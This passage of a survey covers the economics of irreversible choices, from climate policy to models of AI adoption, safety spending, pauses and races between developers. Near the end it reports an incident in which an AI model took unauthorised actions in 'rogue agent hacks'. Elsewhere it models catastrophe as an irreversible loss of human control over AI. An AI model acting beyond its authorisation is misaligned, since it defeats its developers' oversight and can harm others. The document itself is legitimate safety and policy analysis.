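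Society may also have to choose without agreed probabilities. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 versions of climate-economy models and found the best emissions path for each. They tested every path in every version and measured its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best path for that version. The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions in 2050. The path that maximises expected welfare, with each version weighted equally, gets there almost 30 years later.

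Emitting 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about 15 times as much in the worst cases. Most of the largest regrets come from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect economists still dispute. Choosing the path with the lowest average regret also gave 2050, so the date does not depend only on the worst case. But these results assume fixed paths, and a society that could change course would suffer less from either mistake.

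### Four decades of learning about climate sensitivity

Estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet have narrowed slowly. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same likely range. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, with a best estimate of 3°C.

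The range narrowed by half in 42 years, while the concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 337 to 416 ppm. That comparison is generous, because Charney's panel attached no probability to its range. The IPCC's wider "very likely" range in 2021, 2 to 5°C, is as wide as the one from 1979.

In 1997, Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed that society would know the right ceiling for carbon dioxide by 2020. By then, scientists knew much more about the climate, but economists still disagreed widely about the damage from climate change. In Rennels and colleagues' models, the main sources of regret were damage and future population, growth and emissions. Waiting alone did not produce the knowledge assumed in the more optimistic models. People did learn quickly that clean energy could be cheap, but they learned this largely by building it.

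The bottom of the likely range rose by 1°C while the top fell by only 0.5°C, so research removed more of the mild outcomes than of the severe ones. The mild outcomes were what made waiting valuable in Pindyck's models. Someone who waited hoping for good news mostly did not get it, though this doesn't prove that waiting was a mistake given what people knew in 1979.

Tipping points may be even harder to learn about. Tankov (2025) modelled a society that doesn't know how much carbon it can emit before tipping and can't reliably measure whether tipping has already happened. The best policy in the model alternates between strong and weak periods as perceived risk changes. Because the model assumes that people are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point, it is more useful for explaining why policy might swing back and forth than for justifying any particular swing.

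### What carbon removal can undo

Kolstad and the Ulphs assumed that net emissions could not fall below zero. This was too strict physically, because people can remove carbon dioxide from the air by growing forests or using machines that capture and bury it. But it was much closer to what society can do soon.

The IPCC's central estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Lowering the temperature by 0.1°C therefore means removing roughly 220 billion tonnes, nearly six years of current fossil emissions. At $100 a tonne, an optimistic price for removal by machine, that would cost $22 trillion.

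*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner et al., 2024) examines what happens if warming exceeds a limit and then falls back below it. Lowering temperatures reduces long-term risks compared with only stopping the rise, and it slows the loss of ice. But seas keep rising for centuries after an overshoot, and each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres by 2300. Regional climates may not return to what they were, and extinct species do not come back. Carbon removal can therefore repair part of the damage in the two-period rule, at a high price, but not all of it.

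Schleussner and colleagues also warn that the climate may respond more strongly than expected. Guarding against that would require the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and they doubt that society can build it. In the earlier example with the ban, the ability to remove carbon justified higher emissions today. A society that emits more for that reason is relying on equipment it has not built and that would arrive too late to reverse a tipping point.

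### Repealed rules and spent money

Climate policy has proved easier to undo than the models of permanent emission cuts assumed. Australia introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne in July 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later.

The United States has repeatedly reversed its climate policy. It left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the United Nations climate convention, which takes effect a year after formal notice. In July 2025 Congress cut short many clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for the agency's limits on emissions from cars, and opponents challenged the repeal in court.

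These cases weaken Pindyck's argument that adopting a policy commits society to its whole future cost, because a later government can stop collecting a carbon tax or paying a subsidy.

But repealing a policy does not return what people have already spent. Australian companies still had to pay the carbon price for the last year before its repeal. In December 2025 Ford announced about $19.5 billion in charges as it scaled back its plans for electric vehicles, citing weak demand and changes in regulation. A wind farm, by contrast, costs little to run, so it keeps producing electricity after the subsidy for new ones ends. How much of a policy's cost can be recovered therefore depends on what people built because of it and whether that is still useful without the policy.

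Besides discouraging long-lived investments, repeal can leave a policy gap that takes years to fill. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014 and did not put binding, declining limits on its largest industrial emitters until 2023.

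## 2021–2025: The first economic models of adopting AI under irreversible harm

Economists studying AI asked how quickly society should adopt a useful technology that might prove harmful, whereas climate economists had asked how quickly it should give up a harmful one it already depended on. Daron Acemoglu, who had co-written the 2012 model of directed research, published an essay on the possible harms of AI in 2021. When an open letter in 2023 called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, there was little economic analysis of whether slowing down would ever make sense.

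### Adopting AI one sector at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built one of the first models of adopting AI when its harms may be irreversible. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to AI, whose productivity grows faster. But AI may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector that uses AI would like to switch back, but some can't. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

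Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a random time, so each year without one makes people more confident that AI is safe. A sector should use AI if the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

**N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]**

N and O are the sector's yearly output with AI and with the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N. The bracket adds up a stuck sector's losses, which are the old output it can no longer produce and the continuing net damage.

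In the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using AI then cannot stop using it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the discount rate is 4%. AI starts out no more productive than the old technology, whose productivity grows by 2% a year. The table shows the adoption path these assumptions imply if no disaster happens.

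| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | Sectors using AI, if it grows by 2.6% a year | Sectors using AI, if it grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 13% | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because the least dangerous sectors can start using AI while society keeps the choice open in the others. It speeds up because the net damage society can accept in a sector is roughly proportional to 1/μ, so it about doubles each time μ halves. Once μ is small, this happens about every 14 years, so the acceptable damage grows by larger and larger amounts. Adoption speeds up this way if sectors differ in how much damage AI could do. If they differ instead in how much they gain from AI, learning tends to make adoption level off.

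The last column shows that, surprisingly, society should use less of the faster-growing technology after the first couple of decades. One reason is that damage grows with AI's productivity, so a stuck sector loses more. The other is that when future output will be very large, a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of it. The formula multiplies the net damage by 1/(ρ − g_N), which is 71 when AI grows by 2.6% a year and 500 when it grows by 3.8%.

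That second figure is so high because 3.8% is very close to the discount rate of 4%. If the discount rate is 5%, the faster technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36, so the surprising result disappears over the period that matters. The model also assumes that a stuck sector's damage keeps growing forever and that nobody finds a partial remedy. Faster growth can therefore justify slower adoption, but only if the harm is large, lasting and tied to AI's productivity, and people care a great deal about the distant future.

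### Harm that firms ignore

Firms adopt AI too early if they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm counts only the square root of the damage, so it treats a damage of 4 as 2. With the slower-growing technology, it would start using AI around year 29, although it should wait until about year 40.

A tax on using AI can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. But the right tax differs between sectors, and a government may not know enough to set each one. A single tax works only if the sectors that do the most harm to society are also the ones where firms have the most to lose, which may not be the case. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. In such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while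 firms in other sectors choose freely whether to use it.

This model is closer to the wild-land problem of 1974 than to climate policy. Adopting AI is the irreversible step, and staying with the old technology keeps the choice open. A sector that waits loses some output but can adopt later at no extra cost, so caution has no sunk cost. Harm also doesn't accumulate before the disaster, as carbon does.

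The most doubtful assumption is that the disaster arrives at the same time whether every sector uses AI or none does, so society could learn of a harm nobody has been exposed to. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mainly for simplicity, though they thought people could recognise many misuses before AI was in full use. They left experiments with early adoption to later research.

### When only use reveals the harm

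Gans (2024) changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, society can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it, as in Fisher and Hanemann's dependent learning. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society allows.

Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4 as well. The table assumes no discounting and shows the highest probability of harm at which society should start using AI in the first period. In the middle row, society is sure to discover any harm by the second period.

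| How society learns | If it can stop using AI | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 25% | 25% |
| From time and laboratory research alone | 25% | 14% |
| Only from use | 40% | 29% |

If the chance of harm is 30% and society can stop using AI, then using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4). But full use reveals whether AI is harmful, which society would not learn by waiting. There is a 70% chance that it is harmless, in which case society gains 1 in the second period. The expected total is 0.5 (−0.2 + 0.7), so society should adopt AI even though it expects to lose at first.

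If society can't stop, it should allow only some uses when the chance of harm is between 14% and 29%, because full use would reveal the truth too late to matter and no use would reveal nothing. Someone who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should therefore adopt it for fewer uses, while someone slightly too pessimistic to adopt it should allow a partial trial. The best share of uses to allow is two-thirds at a 20% chance of harm and a little under half at 27%.

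So the case for faster adoption is strongest when society can learn about a technology only by using it and can reverse the adoption. Gans thought laboratory research could work well for drugs, buildings and other products that people already test before sale. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

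He also suggested making it easier to change course. If developers all pursue one kind of AI, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace it by the time harm appears. He compared this with nuclear power, where early choices served military needs rather than safety. Governments could fund research on neglected designs even while one design dominates the market. (Gans separately examined the choice between research paths.) Governments could also prepare to limit the damage, for instance by keeping a time-stamped archive of historical records that nobody could later falsify with AI.

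Gans had harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind, and his argument does not extend easily to a harm that leaves society unable to respond. By the time using AI revealed such a harm, it would be too late to act, as in Narain and Fisher's model of a climate catastrophe. Gans also assumes that allowing 1% of uses has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. But society may learn enough from a small trial, as the developer did from a tenth of the land, and then there is much less reason to speed up adoption for everyone.

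### Testing and liability

João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles built their model around such trials. A developer can release an algorithm to everyone or first test it on a limited group of users to find out how much it harms society. In their 2026 version, a test on a fraction f of the users needed for certainty succeeds with probability f^α. A test on 1% of that number succeeds 10% of the time if α is 0.5, and 63% of the time if α is 0.1. Gans's assumption corresponds to an α of 1.

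Without regulation, developers test too little because most of the harm falls on other people. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that requiring tests and official approval did not fully solve this when developers also choose how novel to make their algorithms, because they still choose designs that are too risky. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem, but a company can't pay more than it has. If its liability is capped at its revenue, combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome. The main drawback is some unnecessary testing of algorithms that carry little risk.

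By the March 2025 version, Guerreiro and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about approval. They now let developers be more optimistic than the regulator, which weakens liability even without a cap. If a release would earn $5 billion, and the regulator expects it to do $10 billion of harm but the developer expects only $1 billion, the developer will release it even if it must pay for all actual harm. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would need to know what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. The paper therefore recommends that the regulator first decide whether to require a test and then, after seeing the results, whether to allow a full release.

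Both conclusions support testing, but they differ because the later version adds disagreement and takes the algorithm's design as given. The later version also evaluates every policy using the regulator's beliefs, which makes approval look better than it would if the optimists were sometimes right. A regulator worried about both risky designs and optimism would have reason to combine approval with liability.

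In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an algorithm does no further harm once the developer withdraws it, whereas carbon dioxide keeps doing harm after emissions stop. They treat irreversible release as a special case with a single decision, in which the regulator should allow any algorithm whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. This leaves out small, contained testing before release to everyone, which may be most useful when the release can't be undone.

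### Growth against a chance of extinction

Society survives the harm in all of these models. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) instead asked what risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth.

In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that society uses it. Society should keep using it until

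**u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ**

where g is the growth rate, δ is now the yearly risk and u(c) is the well-being from consumption c. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States this is about 6, because people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. The right side is 10%/1% = 10. Society should therefore use AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption.

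How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, γ (the η of the Ramsey rule). If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, and society should not use AI at all for either value of γ. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so these results show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and are not a forecast.

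His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. The table gives the highest one-time chance of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

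When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 units of well-being at today's consumption and only 7 at unlimited consumption. Ordinary growth would close much of that gap anyway. Jones later remarked that people need a fourth flat-screen television less than they need more years to enjoy what they have.

Longer lives are different because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. People discount their future partly because they might die, so halving the death rate lowers their discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. That makes the future worth a third more, which by itself would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

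In climate policy, a lower discount rate usually strengthens the case for precaution. The same is true in Jones's model if AI only raises consumption. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is partly because births stay constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example where the population levels off, Jones still finds that doubling everyone's lifespan could justify a risk of up to 50%.

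In these figures, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider it worse, and Jones acknowledges that this view could justify much more caution. The second model includes the discounting and risk aversion of the Stern–Nordhaus dispute but leaves out learning and delay. Society either takes the gamble now or never does, so the calculation includes no option value. If safety research could lower the risk within a few years, it might be best to wait even when the present risk is below the limit in the table. Later models of pauses and races include the choice to wait.

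### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that AI development would go ahead and asked how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. Jones also compared the risk with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

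His main case has a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Counting only people alive today, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Giving some weight to future generations, equal in number to the present one, raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

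Spending anything is worthwhile only if

**ξ × T × W > 1**

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to remove all of that risk, in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the spending were five times less effective.

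Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend on AI safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. The high average reflects how much people value their lives. Economists have good evidence about that value but almost none about ξ, the effectiveness of the spending, since nobody has tried spending even 1% of GDP on AI safety.

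Jones's model is the closest of these to a decision about abatement. Society spends money early to lower the chance of a permanent loss, and it can't recover that money if the danger was never real. But the model doesn't include learning, so it can't be used to decide whether to spend the full amount at once or start with less and find out which safety research works.

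## 2025–2026: Pauses, speed limits and races in AI

The first models of AI adoption each included one way of learning. Society learned by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and by using AI in the main case of Gans's model. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both, and ask how a regulator should control a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm.

### A speed limit on scaling

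In their model, an AI company chooses how far to scale up its technology in each period. The technology is either beneficial, so that more of it is always better for society, or dangerous, so that more is always worse, and nobody knows at first which. The company and the regulator learn more as the company scales up and as time passes. The two can interact, since some side effects of a large deployment may appear only years later. The company sees everything the regulator sees, and perhaps more. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it ignores part of the harm or because it would capture an outsized share of the gains.

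The regulator could tax scaling, cap it or combine the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit offers the best worst-case guarantee. In each period, the regulator caps scaling at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself, using only its own information. The company can go slower without penalty but can't go faster, and the next cap depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

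The rule guarantees that society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the company privately knows and however much harm it ignores. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then no one can do better than the regulator's own best plan.

It is harder to show that private knowledge never makes things worse. Suppose full use of the technology brings society a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 2 if it is dangerous, and the company counts only half the loss. The regulator thinks danger is 25% likely and allows full use, which is worth 0.25 to society on average (0.75 − 0.25 × 2). The company then runs a private test. A quarter of the time, the result raises the probability of danger to 70%, and otherwise it lowers it to 10%. After a bad result the company holds back, because it would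 expect to lose 0.4 even counting only half the loss. After a good result it goes ahead, which is worth 0.7 to society. The average gain rises to 0.525 (0.75 × 0.7). If the test were too weak to change the company's mind, the average would stay at 0.25. A company that is more willing to take risks than society will hold back only when society would want it to, so its private knowledge cannot make society worse off.

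A limit also does little good if the regulator will later want to drop it. Some other rules offer the same guarantee, such as a cap that also pays companies for scaling up to it. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payment, because without it a company with bad private news would stop sooner. The plain cap avoids this problem because in every period it is the limit the regulator would choose at that point anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the plain cap is the only rule that is both time-consistent in this sense and optimal in the worst case.

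In the model, companies can scale up later but can never scale back, so going slowly has option value. If companies could withdraw a dangerous system, the regulator could generally let them scale up faster, just as the society in Gans's model should adopt AI more readily if it can stop.

The theorem does not give a figure for the speed limit, and a regulator needs its own view of the dangers to calculate one. A worst-case standard also leaves out what the regulator knows about how careless or well informed companies usually are, so another rule might do better on average. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them.

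### Danger per month and danger per advance

Going slowly can also give people time to make the technology safer, but how much this helps depends on where the danger comes from. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up over time, because a model in use can act against its developers' intentions in any month. Step hazard comes with each advance, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, however long it takes. A pause prevents new step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but state hazard continues to build up.

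Slowing down can therefore make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose AI has to pass through five more stages before the danger ends. Suppose also that each year adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and each stage adds 0.04, however long the stage lasts. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe.

| | Five stages in five years | Five stages in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No progress in safety | 22% | 26% |
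| Safety research steadily cuts both hazards by 20% a year | 14% | 11% |

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for speed. According to Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, they found that faster development can lower total risk when standing still is not safe, as the first row of the table illustrates. The argument weakens if rushing makes each advance more dangerous, or if the extra time from going slower allows enough safety research, as in the second row. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat technology as something that can only speed up or slow down, but a company can also move researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer.

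### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the monthly hazard of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than a year later than it would at full speed, and it stands for the lead over a rival. Both promises depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody knows.

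In the model, a company divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The monthly hazard is

**(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)**

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

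The ceiling is a hazard of about 5% a month. Without any protection, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its compute for safety, so reaching the ceiling takes about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

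One policy that can keep them is to do the safety research first. For a year, the company puts all its compute into safety and does not advance AI capabilities. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so by the end of that year the company has four times as much. It can then follow its original development schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. It is not known whether any policy works between 57% and 69%.

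| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Customer services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 0 | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute on safety | 69% of that | 13% | 8% |
| The same | As assumed | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute on safety | As assumed | 4.1% | 8% |

The 13% understates the loss, because customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the policy, but it is hard to see how a company with no customers would pay for that growth.

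The scenario's numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or derived from them, not estimates. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the year that a rival would need to catch up. It also thought independent safety assessments could cut the risk to 40%. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from that figure by treating the assessments as equivalent to a one-year pause. Gan also cites much lower forecasts of catastrophe, one of 25% by 2100 and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. The 8% is therefore not evidence that a year of safety research would make AI that safe. A more general result is that a strict ceiling requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge, whatever order the work is done in.

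A ceiling on the hazard also protects less than it seems to. A hazard of 5% a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policies in the table do much better only because their hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

If safety research achieves nothing in the scenario, slowing down by cutting the share of compute used for capability research from 50% to 7.7% would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. More safety research does not always require a delay, though. In the companion paper, Gan calculates that taking compute only from customers, without slowing AI development, could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the chance at full speed.

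### Whether and when to pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without it, people die after an ordinary human lifespan, which a superintelligence might greatly extend. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

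Someone who expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it would live longer on average if it were built, as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97%. The same effect made Jones's acceptable risk so high when AI extended lives. Bostrom's more complicated models allow for people valuing extra years less as they get more of them.

Someone willing to take the gamble must still decide when to take it. Suppose 1% of people die each year, as in Jones's model. A one-year pause then deprives existing people of roughly 1% of what they could gain, so it is worthwhile even by Bostrom's standard if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause at the start that moves research compute into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. People who agree with Bostrom about whose interests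 count can therefore favour a pause if they expect safety research to progress quickly.

Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan tested a year-long pause with different start dates. Pausing immediately was best if safety research stayed equally productive and its results remained useful for later models. It was also best if safety research became three times as productive by the end. But if half of what people had learned also became useless along the way, the best time to start was after nine months, which lowered the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. A late pause leaves little room for error, because most of the danger comes in the last few months.

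Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. One worry is that unused chips pile up and AI then advances very fast when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario this rush is harmless and even helpful, because the company spends less time with the most dangerous models. That result assumes that advancing twice as fast only doubles the monthly step hazard, an assumption that people worried about a rush would dispute.

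Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, read Bostrom as mostly in favour of accelerating AI, which Häggström called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The more basic objection is that the calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out all the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that other factors matter, and he sets aside the question of which timing would minimise the risk of extinction. The paper therefore supports speed only for someone who gives future people little or no weight.

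### Rivals who share the catastrophe

A company that would like to wait may expect its rivals to go ahead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task people can. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and whoever deployed it first wins a prize worth V. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each rival D, whichever of them caused it. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

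Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect a rival's choice between them. Each rival deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, however bad the catastrophe would be. The table shows how large the prize must be if π is 0.8 and I is 10.

| Cost of catastrophe to each rival | In a race | If one developer had no rival | If both counted each other's losses |
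|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", because a rival deploys there even though it expects to lose by deploying. The race gets worse if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. If a rival believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and the other side's with probability 0.75, the threshold in the first row falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and a larger catastrophe lowers it further.

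Tan concludes that waiting has effectively no value. But the cancellation depends on comparing deployment now with deployment by the rival at the same moment. It leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if this company waits, and suppose both get zero if neither does. The company should then deploy only if

**πV > I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D**

The threshold is independent of the cost of catastrophe only if q is exactly 1. If q is 0.9, the threshold is 15 when the catastrophe costs 100 and 37.5 when it costs 1,000. A worse catastrophe is therefore still a deterrent, even though the rival will probably deploy anyway.

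The rival's deployment date also matters, because AGI in Tan's model becomes safer with more research time. If the rival would deploy a year later, when the chance of safety has risen from 0.8 to 0.85, letting it deploy first reduces everyone's risk. With D at 100, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 18.75. A shared catastrophe therefore does not remove the value of waiting unless the rival is also certain to deploy at once. Tan does not calculate an option value either. The thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves the value of waiting to later research.

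Tan accepts part of this. If monitoring shows that the rival can't deploy for a long time, a company can take the catastrophe into account again and put safety first. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the benefit of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas rivals already in a race expect each other to accelerate. This assumption about rivals may hold in some races, but agreements or monitoring could make it less accurate.

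Near the end of a race, monitoring may lead a company to deploy in a hurry because it sees that its rival is almost ready. Tan suggests combining monitoring with a guarantee that the loser gets part of the prize. In the first row of the table, a guaranteed share of 40% would raise the threshold in a race to 62.5, the best level for both rivals together. Tan also considers requiring developers to pay a deposit that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. To deter this fully, the deposit would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each rival. Nobody could afford that if the catastrophe were global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

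### The pauses and delays of 2026

AI companies briefly slowed down several times in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

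Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, and it was not a response to an incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and Amodei proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days.

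The AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week delay to one training run would delay dangerous AI by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At the rate Gan assumes for ordinary safety research, six extra weeks would remove about 11% of all later hazard, but two or three days would remove less than 1%. The smaller figure probably understates the value of Anthropic's decision, because the people it moved can do more safety research even if capabilities arrive no later.

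The waiting period may have a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay superintelligence by that much.

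A fixed wait is also simpler than Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, which tightens or loosens as evidence arrives. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposals for legislation do include a speed limit, meant to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Competition limits how long a single company can wait. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They said in their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow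 down alone.

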